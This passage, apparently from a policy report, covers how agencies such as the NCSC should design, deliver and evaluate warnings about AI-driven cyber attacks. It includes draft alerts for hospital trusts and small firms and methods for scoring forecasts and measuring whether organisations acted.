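| Expiry | None | None, but new tests replace it | Only if a rule forces it | A set date | When the owner installs the fix | When a new scan finds no flaw |
| Reach to small organisations | Wide but shallow, through the news | Poor | Wide | Fair, through trade bodies | Poor without IT staff | Limited by contact details (**T**) |
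| Cost of a false alarm | Low, because it asks for little | Low | High, because it affects everyone | Moderate, within one sector | Staff hours at every affected organisation | Low if one owner can check quickly (**P**) |
| Help given to attackers | Almost none | Some, by showing which model to seek | Almost none | Some, by pointing to weak sectors | Some, by naming the flaw | Little, unless the list leaks |

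Only three of the 48 judgements rest on trials with organisations, and all three concern direct notice. Those trials, which notified website and network owners, support telling owners about their own systems, but in one of them few reports reached a reader.

That evidence doesn't show that direct notice is best for every purpose. The Zero Energy result wasn't about a particular product, so the NCSC could not have sent hospitals a direct notice about it. Nobody has run a comparable trial on letters to directors or sector levels, so an agency that relied only on trial evidence would give no warning about rising capability.

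The judgements about false alarms also depend on what the agency asks for. A mistaken letter does little harm mainly because readers can ignore it without anyone noticing. If ministers wrote to boards telling them to close their websites, a mistaken letter would do more harm than a false alarm from any other design in the table.

The national level does worst. It reaches many organisations quickly, but a hospital gains little from a fast message with no guidance on what to do.

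### Designs that work together

The most useful combination is standing advice for each sector, alerts about specific flaws, and direct notices to the most exposed organisations, which may not know they have the flaw or may not have acted on it.

Standing advice also makes the other two faster. The day before the fixes came out in the PHP emergency, the NCSC had to ask organisations to list their PHP systems. A trust that already had a list could have started installing the fixes as soon as they arrived. The advice should therefore ask for an up-to-date list of systems and a contact who answers at night, since any emergency will require both.

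Standing advice can also be specific. Some measures in Singapore's April advisory included a fallback. For instance, CSA asked organisations to require a second proof of identity when administrators log in or, if a system couldn't support that, to accept connections only from approved addresses. The advisory set no deadlines, but an agency could add them by sector.

Direct notices should go to owners known to be exposed. At the rate in the Heartbleed experiment, emailing 1,000 owners with the flaw would add about 127 fixes. If an agency instead emailed 1,000 firms at random, and 2% of them had the flaw, it would add two or three fixes and send 980 firms a false alarm. Scanning for the flaw first would produce about 50 times as many fixes per email, although the exact figures would differ for another flaw.

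The scan results can then improve the standing advice. The NCSC already uses its scans to estimate the UK's exposure to newly published flaws and to track how owners fix them. If it sorted the results by sector, it would have some of the exposure data that a matrix needs and that a test like Zero Energy can't supply.

The remaining designs serve narrower purposes. AISI's post provides evidence that the sector advice can link to. A letter to directors is worth sending when following the advice requires money, perhaps once a year before boards set their budgets. Directors would start to ignore these letters if one followed every test result.

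Alert designs can contradict one another when used together, as the current British deadlines do. The NHS limit of 14 days and the Cyber Essentials limit both conflict with the NCSC's "within hours". NHS England and the NCSC should agree on one set of deadlines before either sends more messages.

The designs also need different degrees of secrecy. A sector level has to be public, but a list of exposed hospitals would be very useful to a criminal. The NHS already labels its alerts by who may see them. Anyone can read alerts with the most open label. Details of an organisation's exposure may go only to its staff and to suppliers who need to know, and the strictest label normally excludes suppliers too.

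### The case for one well-known channel

There is a strong argument for a simpler system, with one national channel that everyone knows and the same layout for every message. The owner of a small firm wants to know whether a message is genuine and what to do about it, and doesn't care whether it is standing advice or an alert. Each extra design gives the owner another logo to recognise and another inbox to watch.

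The evidence on inconsistent warnings supports this. In the Swiss picnic experiment, a difference in appearance alone made people less willing to protect themselves. The trials with website owners also support it, because so few reports reached anybody that the agency might do more good by spending money on correcting the contact list for its first channel than on adding a second or third.

A single alert channel also makes fraud easier to spot. Proactive Notifications are unsolicited emails about a problem with a computer, and many scams begin the same way. CyberMaterial reports that the genuine emails never have attachments or ask for payment or personal details. Readers would find it easier to remember one rule like this than a different rule for each service.

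The NHS comes close to this arrangement. According to NHS England's *Threat advice and intelligence*, it grades alerts low, medium or high, sends high-severity ones at once and collects others in a weekly email. The same source describes separate alerts to individual organisations about problems that monitoring has found. So hospitals can get general, urgent and organisation-specific warnings from one sender they know.

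As that example shows, an agency can send several kinds of message through one channel. But it shouldn't send every message to everyone, because a firm that receives 44 alerts a week will soon ignore them all, even if it recognises the sender.

A single channel needs a backup, though. NHS England took its response service offline for four hours one evening in May to install updates. A hospital under attack may also lose its email just when it needs instructions. Text messages to staff phones, which the NHS already offers, would still arrive.

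Even a perfect alert channel can't make organisations act on warnings. NHS England's *NHS Cyber Alerts Service* cites the WannaCry attack of May 2017 as an example of what happens when they don't. The channel therefore also has to carry replies, including explanations of why an NHS trust couldn't do what the agency asked.

The three kinds of message would probably work best with the same sender and layout, but with different first lines to tell them apart, such as "Advice for your sector", "Fix this product" and "We found this on your system".

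### An alert for a hospital trust

The December evidence concerns a general rise in capability, so it supports the first kind of message. The draft below is a time-limited notice to add to the standing advice for mid-sized trusts.

The harm described has a precedent. A ransomware group attacked Synnovis, a company that tests blood for hospitals, and disrupted services at King's College and Guy's and St Thomas' in London, according to ITPro's *NHS England launches cyber charter to shore up vendor security practices*.

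The lowest probability in the draft, 0.1%, comes from the earlier calculation that divided the NCSC's national forecast among 200 operators. **The best estimate, the upper limit, the length of disruption and the deadlines are invented for illustration.**

> **Yellow: AI-driven cyber attack. For hospital trusts, 7 December 2026 to 1 March 2027**
>
> 1. Attackers could cut your staff off from patient records and blood results for two weeks or more. You might have to cancel operations and divert ambulances.
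> 2. We estimate a 0.5% chance (1 in 200) of this at a typical trust by 1 March. The true figure could be between 0.1% and 2%.
> 3. We have low confidence in this estimate because nobody has tested the newest AI models against a defended hospital network.
> 4. **Head of IT, by 18 December:** list every system that can be reached from the internet, and disconnect any that you cannot update. If you cannot disconnect one, put it behind a login.
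> 5. **Chief executive, by 8 January:** name someone who can isolate the network at any hour, and phone them one night to check.
> 6. **Chief nurse, by 29 January:** rehearse one shift on one ward without electronic records, and list what staff could not do.
> 7. Use the NHS cyber alert service to report each action as finished or tell us what prevented it.
> 8. We will replace this alert on 1 March. We will review it within two days if an AI model that anyone can download passes the UK's hardest hacking test, or if an AI-driven attack gets past a hospital's security team.

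| Line | Finding that supports it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | In the proposed matrix, a severe harm with a chance below 1% in three months is yellow. The American terrorism colours had no expiry date and rarely came down. | Reasoning |
| 1. Impact | In the flood experiment, a description of impacts made people playing managers more willing to close. A study of real wind warnings found no such effect. | Public |
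| 2. Probability | Readers take in a range much better from the sentence itself than from a separate table. | Public |
| 3. Confidence | People confuse confidence with probability, so each has its own sentence. Admitting uncertainty in numbers costs little trust. | Public |
| 4. Exposure | Exposure affected the clinics' risk most in the earlier example, and it was the NCSC's first priority in December. | Reasoning |
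| 5. Response | The NCSC expects such attacks to be detectable, as KBY Technologies reports, but that helps only if somebody responds. | Reasoning |
| 6. Rehearsal | Better AI models don't change how long a ward can work on paper. | Reasoning |
| 7. Reply | Federal agencies, which had to obey CISA's deadlines, met them more often than other organisations did. | Reasoning |
| 8. Review | Open-weight models have trailed the best models by four to seven months, but AISI warns that this doesn't predict how soon they will match the latest jumps. | Reasoning |

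Alerts at the proposed yellow level should contain one measure, and this one contains three. But each measure goes to a different person, so unlike the hikers in the Swiss experiment, nobody has to find their task in a long list.

The actions also have to be cheap. Suppose a successful attack would cost the trust £10 million and the three actions together would halve the expected loss. At a 0.5% chance of an attack, they are worth up to £25,000 in the first three months. That figure falls to £5,000 at 0.1% and rises to £100,000 at 2%. A few days of staff time fits within most of that range, but closing an outpatient department for a week would not. The list and the rehearsal will also stay useful after March, so they are worth somewhat more.

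At the top of the probability range, a 2% chance of severe harm would make the alert amber. The agency could still reasonably issue it at yellow, because the best estimate is well below the 1% boundary, but it should tell trusts that the level could rise quickly.

The alert also does little to protect trusts from attacks on their suppliers. The Synnovis attackers hit a supplier, so a trust could have completed lines 4 and 5 perfectly and still lost its blood results. Of the alert's actions, only the rehearsal would have helped. ITPro describes NHS England's separate response, a charter of eight security commitments for suppliers. Trusts could be asked in a later alert which of their suppliers have signed it.

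The trials with organisations tested messages about a particular fault, so they don't support any of the lines in this alert. For some trusts, the agency could add a line about what its scans had found, such as "On 4 December we found a remote-access server at your north site that is missing its latest security update." There is better evidence that this kind of line works than there is for anything else in the alert, so the agency should put it first for any trust that needs it.

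### What changes for a small firm

A firm with 12 employees and no security staff has no head of IT to make a list and nobody to isolate a network at night. Even guidance in plain language can assume expertise that such a firm lacks. The NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, for example, recommends a tested response plan, which the owner of a small shop may not know how to write.

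In the earlier section's invented estimate, companies without Cyber Essentials have about a 2% chance of a serious break-in this winter, four times the figure for the hospital trust. But the likely harm is days without a main service, with no danger to life, so the alert level is still yellow.

> **Yellow: AI-driven cyber attack. For firms without IT security staff, 7 December 2026 to 1 March 2027.** Criminals are using AI to break in through old and forgotten equipment. You could lose your orders, invoices and email for a week. We estimate that this will happen to about 2 in every 100 firms like yours by 1 March, though the true number could be from 1 to 5. We have low confidence in this estimate because victims often report attacks late. **By 18 December,** ask whoever looks after your computers: "Can the internet reach anything of ours that does not update itself?" If so, ask them to turn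 on automatic updates or disconnect it. If nobody looks after them, turn on automatic updates yourself, starting with your internet router. We will replace this message on 1 March.

The three actions are now one, which the owner can complete by forwarding an email. The message leaves out the events that would trigger a review, because knowing them would not change what an owner does. The agency would still review the advice when those events occurred, and send a new message if the advice changed. A firm whose equipment already updates itself would gain more from storing a copy of its orders away from the office network, as requested in the earlier notice for manufacturers, and that could be the task in March.

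Getting an alert to a firm is harder than writing one. Early Warning needs a domain name or a fixed internet address, and a business that uses a free email account and an ordinary broadband line may have neither. Such a firm is more likely to open a message from its bank, accountant or trade association, but those bodies would have to agree to pass on the agency's text unchanged.

IT suppliers may be the best route, since one supplier often looks after many small firms. The NHS service already lets a person responsible for several organisations respond for all of them, and the NCSC could offer suppliers the same option. A supplier with 40 clients could then check them all and send one reply. It would also need the warning sooner than its clients, because an attacker who broke into the supplier might be able to reach all 40.

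## Checking whether a warning worked

When an IT supplier reports that its 40 clients have taken the steps in an alert, the agency knows that they acted. It also has to check whether it was right about the danger and whether acting kept anyone safe, because a warning can succeed on one of these three and fail on another. A hospital that rehearses a shift without electronic records will be better prepared for a power cut, even if the AI attack never comes. A forecast can also be accurate but help nobody because everyone ignores it.

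### Whether the forecast was right

The simplest check sorts an agency's decisions into four groups. In this invented example, the agency considers 100 software flaws in a year and issues alerts for 20 of them.

| | Attackers used the flaw | Attackers did not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Agency issued an alert | 12 hits | 8 false alarms |
| Agency issued no alert | 3 misses | 77 correct silences |

The false alarm ratio is 8 out of 20, or 40%. The hit rate is 12 out of 15, or 80%. An agency should publish both, because it can always improve one by making the other worse. If this agency had issued alerts about all 100 flaws, it would have caught every attack, but with a false alarm ratio of 85%. The share of correct decisions is much less informative. This agency got 89% right, but an agency that never issued an alert would have got 85% right.

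The table also counts an alert issued at 51% certainty the same as one issued at 99%. The *Brier score* measures how close the stated probabilities were to what happened. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)² across all forecasts, where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

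Suppose the agency gave a 60% chance of attack for each flaw it issued an alert about and 4% for each of the others. Suppose also that a more confident agency issued the same alerts but gave chances of 95% and 1%.

| Group | Flaws | Squared error at 60% and 4% | Squared error at 95% and 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 12 | 0.16 | 0.0025 |
| False alarms | 8 | 0.36 | 0.9025 |
| Misses | 3 | 0.9216 | 0.9801 |
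| Correct silences | 77 | 0.0016 | 0.0001 |
| **Brier score (average)** | 100 | **0.077** | **0.102** |

Both agencies have the same hits and false alarms, but the bolder one scores worse because it was overconfident. The score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 30%, and a worse score of 0.25 by reporting 10% to sound reassuring.

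### Why harm is hard to verify

Calculating either measure requires knowing whether the event happened, which is difficult to establish for impact-based warnings even in meteorology. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) reports that the Met Office checks its impact-based warnings partly by judgement but has no objective method, and that a recent attempt to develop one ran into difficulties. Loose definitions are part of the problem. If a service describes impacts only in general terms, two forecasters who agree on the probabilities can issue warnings of different colours, and nobody can say afterwards which colour was right.

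Records of damage are also patchy. According to a report quoted by CODATA, an international committee on scientific data, only 13% of the WMO's members have comprehensive records of the harm that hazards cause, and more than a third have none. *Some comments on the reliability of NOAA's Storm Events Database* (dos Santos, 2016) found that over half of the records in the main American storm database lacked damage reports. In *Challenges and Opportunities Using Impact Data for Impact-based Forecast Verification*, Wyatt and Robbins (2023) examined seven free sources of impact data for six kinds of bias, such as leaving out events below a certain size. They suggest combining several sources.

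Records of computer attacks have similar problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* and The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026) report the NCSC's annual figures.

| Year to 31 August | Reports received | Incidents the NCSC supported | Nationally significant incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

Reports rose by 6% while nationally significant incidents fell by 61%, so an official could use the same table to argue that things were getting worse or better. Such a steep fall may partly reflect which cases the NCSC took on and how it classified them. It would be wrong to credit the AI warnings for the fall, because they began only in April 2026, more than halfway through the second year.

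Protection also changes the outcome. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms, an agency that had forecast 100 break-ins would seem to have exaggerated tenfold, because 900 firms installed the fix. It should forecast what will happen to firms that don't install the fix, and check those firms. This is still imperfect, because firms that ignore warnings probably neglect other precautions.

Taggart and Wilke propose stricter rules for risk matrices, and the AI matrix proposed earlier breaks two of them. One rule is that the lowest row should never produce a warning. Under the AI matrix, any chance of severe harm below 1% is yellow, so taken literally, every hospital would be under a permanent yellow warning. Adding a row for chances below 0.1% that is green throughout would fix this. The draft hospital alert would stay yellow, because its best estimate was 0.5%.

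The other rule is that each level of harm should include the worse ones. In Taggart and Wilke's example, a forecast gives moderate, severe and extreme rain a 9% chance each. If a warning requires 10% in any one category, the service issues none, despite a 27% chance of at least moderate rain. The AI matrix should therefore rate the chance of "serious harm or worse".

### Scoring the NCSC's forecasts

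The NCSC has published two earlier assessments that can be at least partly checked. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* came out on 24 January 2024 and looked two years ahead. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* came out on 7 May 2025. Both use the Probability Yardstick, so the table uses the midpoint of each term's range as the forecast.

| Judgement | Forecast | What happened by early December 2026 | Brier score |
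|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: more advanced uses of AI in cyber operations are "unlikely" before 2025 | 30% | Probably did not happen. In May 2025 the NCSC still expected only highly capable states to exploit AI's full potential in the near term. | 0.09 |
| 2025: criminal use of AI is "highly likely" to increase by 2027 | 85% | Almost certainly happened. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. | 0.02 |
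| 2025: the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks is "unlikely" to 2027 | 30% | Depends on the meaning of "development" | 0.09 or 0.49 |
| 2024: AI will "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over two years | 97.5% | Cannot be settled | None |

If "development" means that the ability exists, the third event has arguably happened, because the Astra models took over Zero Energy without human help, although they had a foothold and faced no security team. If it means that attackers carry out such attacks, there is no public evidence of one yet. The second reading fits better, because the assessment also said that skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop". That reading gives 0.09, which is provisional because the forecast period may run until the end of 2027.

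The three scores average 0.07 with that reading, which is good, and 0.20 with the other, which is not much better than saying 50% every time. How good the NCSC's record looks therefore depends on one undefined word. Three forecasts are far too few to judge the NCSC's calibration in any case.

The fourth judgement compares the attacks that happened with those that would have happened without AI, and nobody can observe the second group. It also gives no amount, so one additional attack would make the part about volume true. NCSC (2024) stated in that year's annual review that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks, but it was assessing its own forecast. The count of nationally significant incidents rose from 89 to 204 in the year to August 2025 and then fell to 80, but it doesn't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't.

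Several other judgements are too vague to score:

- In 2024 the NCSC thought AI would "likely contribute" to the global ransomware threat. One gang with a chatbot would count as a contribution. The NCSC news release went further and said in its headline that the threat was "expected to rise".
- In 2025 it saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become easier for advanced attackers to break into by 2027, if defences lagged or stayed the same. Someone would first have to decide whether defences had lagged.
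- The whole 2024 assessment assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI". Unless somebody rules on whether that assumption held, it can excuse any wrong forecast.

Easy forecasts cause the opposite problem. The 2025 assessment gave a "remote chance" that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. Counting that forecast as correct would improve the average from 0.07 to 0.05, even though it took no skill.

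The 2024 assessment also forecast that AI would give skilled attackers "minimal uplift" in moving through a network after breaking in, and would give novices none. The forecast ran to January 2026, and Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones that April. Even if the forecast was right for the two years it covered, it would have badly misled anyone still relying on it in spring.

### Whether organisations acted

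An agency can collect several measures of action, and each can mislead.

| Measure | How to collect it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to patch | Scan affected systems every few days | Outside scans miss internal systems |
| Exposed systems before and after | Scan a month before the warning and a month after | Firms add new systems, or block the scanner |
| Enrolment in warning services | Count new subscribers | Signing up doesn't fix anything |
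| Acknowledgement by boards | Ask for the meeting date and the decision | A board can discuss a risk and leave it alone |

The agency should measure time to patch by reporting the share of all affected organisations that installed the fix by the deadline. A median time can leave out those that never installed it. If 300 of 1,000 firms install a fix in a median of ten days and the other 700 do nothing, reporting only the median would make the warning look successful.

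Counting exposed systems is probably the best measure for the December advice, because reducing exposure was the NCSC's first priority. Martin reports that the agency plans a £70 million centre to find weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Its scans could supply the "before" figures if they start early enough. However, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, according to The Next Web, and scans reveal little about two of them, phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. Scans can find weaknesses in the other two, public-facing applications and remote services.

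Enrolment and acknowledgements are easy to count but are the least informative measures of safety. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC's Early Warning service alerted 8,500 organisations to signs of a suspected break-in. It would be more useful to know how many of them investigated and how many found an intruder.

Weather services face the same choice of measures. *Research gaps and challenges for impact-based forecasts and warnings*, by Potter, Kox and colleagues, describes workshops in 2022 where forecasters and researchers suggested using surveys after an event, data on mobile phone movements and an app for recording what people did. Surveys would also suit organisations, because the agency could use them to find out why a firm did nothing. The agency should compare a sample of the answers with its scans, because people tend to report doing more than they did.

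None of these measures shows that the warning caused the change. Firms that installed the PHP fixes had the NCSC's alert, but headlines, suppliers' emails and worried customers could also have prompted them to act.

### Whether acting reduced harm

Careful firms are more likely to act on a warning and are also safer for other reasons, so comparing firms that acted with firms that didn't won't show whether the warning worked. A trial avoids this problem by choosing at random who receives which message.

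An agency could test an alert about a flaw in remote-access software by scanning for firms that have the flaw and randomly dividing them into two groups. Both groups receive the same instruction and deadline, but one group's alert also describes what the firm could lose. After 14 days, the agency scans again and compares the share of firms in each group that still have the flaw, including firms that never opened the message. It should publish the measure and the deadline beforehand so that it can't pick the most flattering result later.

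Suppose that 30% of firms patch in time with the ordinary version, and the agency wants to be able to detect a rise to 35%. The number needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65] / (0.35 − 0.30)² ≈ 1,370.

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real five-point rise. About 1,400 firms per group would be enough. If 420 firms in one group and 490 in the other patched in time, the estimated gain would be five points, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 8.5.

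All 2,800 firms must have the flaw, so if only 2% of firms do, the agency has to scan about 140,000 to find enough. It may also need more firms if many share an IT supplier, because a supplier tends to patch its clients together. With 40 clients per supplier and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, the required number almost triples, to just over 4,000 per group. There are too few hospitals for this kind of trial. With 100 in each group, it could reliably detect only a rise in the share patched from 30% to about 49%.

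This trial measures whether wording changes patching, not whether it reduces harm. To measure harm directly, the agency would have to count break-ins, which are too rare. Suppose an unpatched firm has a 2% chance of a break-in over three months and patching halves that chance. Raising patching from 30% to 35% would then cut the average chance from 1.7% to 1.65%, and detecting that difference would take about a million firms per group. Financial losses would be even harder to compare, because one case can outweigh all the others. Jaguar Land Rover, for example, reported direct costs of about £196 million from its 2025 attack.

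The agency can instead estimate the two steps separately. The trial shows how many more firms patch, and comparing patched and unpatched copies of the same decoy server shows how much the fix helps against real attackers. On the figures above, sending the better version to 100,000 affected firms would lead 5,000 more to patch in time and prevent about 50 break-ins. This estimate would be too high if attackers would rarely have targeted the firms that the new wording persuades.

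### Withholding a warning

Comparing two versions of a warning is easy to defend, because every firm gets the instruction. Finding out whether a warning works at all requires withholding it from some firms, and an agency can't ethically leave firms exposed to a known danger for a test.

An agency can test its direct notices without permanently withholding them from anyone. It releases the public alert to everyone at once and sends the direct notices in a random order over several days. Firms still waiting for a notice serve as the comparison group, as in the Heartbleed experiment. If the agency has too few staff to phone everyone on the first day, some firms have to wait anyway, and a random order is fair. Hospitals and other essential services should still be notified first and left out of the trial.

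Whether a delay is acceptable depends on how likely a break-in is during it. Suppose 1,400 firms wait three days for a notice that would have led 13% of them, or 182 firms, to install a fix that works completely. If an unpatched firm has a 2% chance of a break-in over three months, the delay causes about 0.1 break-ins. If attackers are already using the flaw and the chance is 10% a week, the delay causes about eight. An agency can stagger notices about standing advice, but it should send notices about an active attack as fast as it can. It also needs a rule for ending the trial and notifying everyone as soon as attacks begin.

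A staggered trial, which warns some firms later than others, can measure only what firms do during the delay. It could show whether they disconnected a server within days, but not whether they replaced old equipment within a year.

### Correcting and withdrawing a warning

Agencies sometimes get a warning wrong, and sometimes the danger changes after they publish it. A correction should go to everyone who received the original, through the same channel, and should begin with what they need to do differently. Quietly editing a web page leaves earlier readers with the old instruction. The *Common Alerting Protocol*, a standard format for public alerts, has separate message types for updates and cancellations. Each refers to the original, so software can replace the old message wherever it appears.

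Readers also need to know which precautions to keep. A withdrawal of the draft hospital alert might read as follows. **The error and the figures are invented.**

> **Withdrawn on 18 December 2026: yellow alert for hospital trusts, issued on 7 December**
>
> We misread a test result and overstated the chance of a severe attack by 1 March. We now put it below 1 in 1,000, down from 1 in 200. You no longer need to meet the deadlines in the alert. Any system you disconnected should stay offline unless a service needs it. We still recommend the ward rehearsal, at a time that suits you. We will explain the error by 15 January.

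An alert that simply reaches its end date needs a different notice, which should report what attackers did while it was in force.

Errors can also start in the test itself. Each notice should therefore list the tests it is based on, so that officials can identify which warnings to correct if a test proves faulty.

One participant in the workshops that Potter and colleagues describe counted it as a success if a service could admit poor performance and keep its users' trust, though officials may fear that corrections will damage that trust. AISI set a useful precedent when it revised its estimated doubling time from 8 months to 4.7, because readers can compare the two estimates.

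### A public log of warnings

A public log would record the exact wording of each warning, its probability, its end date, the evidence that would settle it, and eventually the outcome. Writing down the evidence in advance forces the issuer to define its terms. For example, The Next Web quotes the NCSC's forecast that China, Russia and other states will "highly likely" use AI routinely in cyber operations by 2028. To log this forecast, the NCSC would have to specify how many operations count as routine, who decides whether AI was involved, and the forecast's exact end date.

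Long-range forecasts would fill the log slowly. If an agency gives 20 independent forecasts an 85% chance and is perfectly calibrated, about 17 will come true, but anywhere from 14 to 20 (70% to 100%) would be unsurprising. That range is too wide to distinguish good judgement from overconfidence. With 200 forecasts, it narrows to about 80% to 90%. An agency could make and check that many within a year by forecasting which newly published software flaws attackers will use within 30 days. This would test its judgement about software flaws, but not its two-year forecasts about AI.

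A log could also encourage officials to protect their scores by forecasting only what is nearly certain. To discourage this, an outside panel could choose some of the questions and compare the agency's scores with those of a simple rule, such as assuming that last year's rate will continue. The panel would need access to secret evidence to decide whether some forecasts were right, but could publish its verdicts without that evidence. It should also log serious attacks that came without a warning, because a list of past warnings would show false alarms but leave out these misses.
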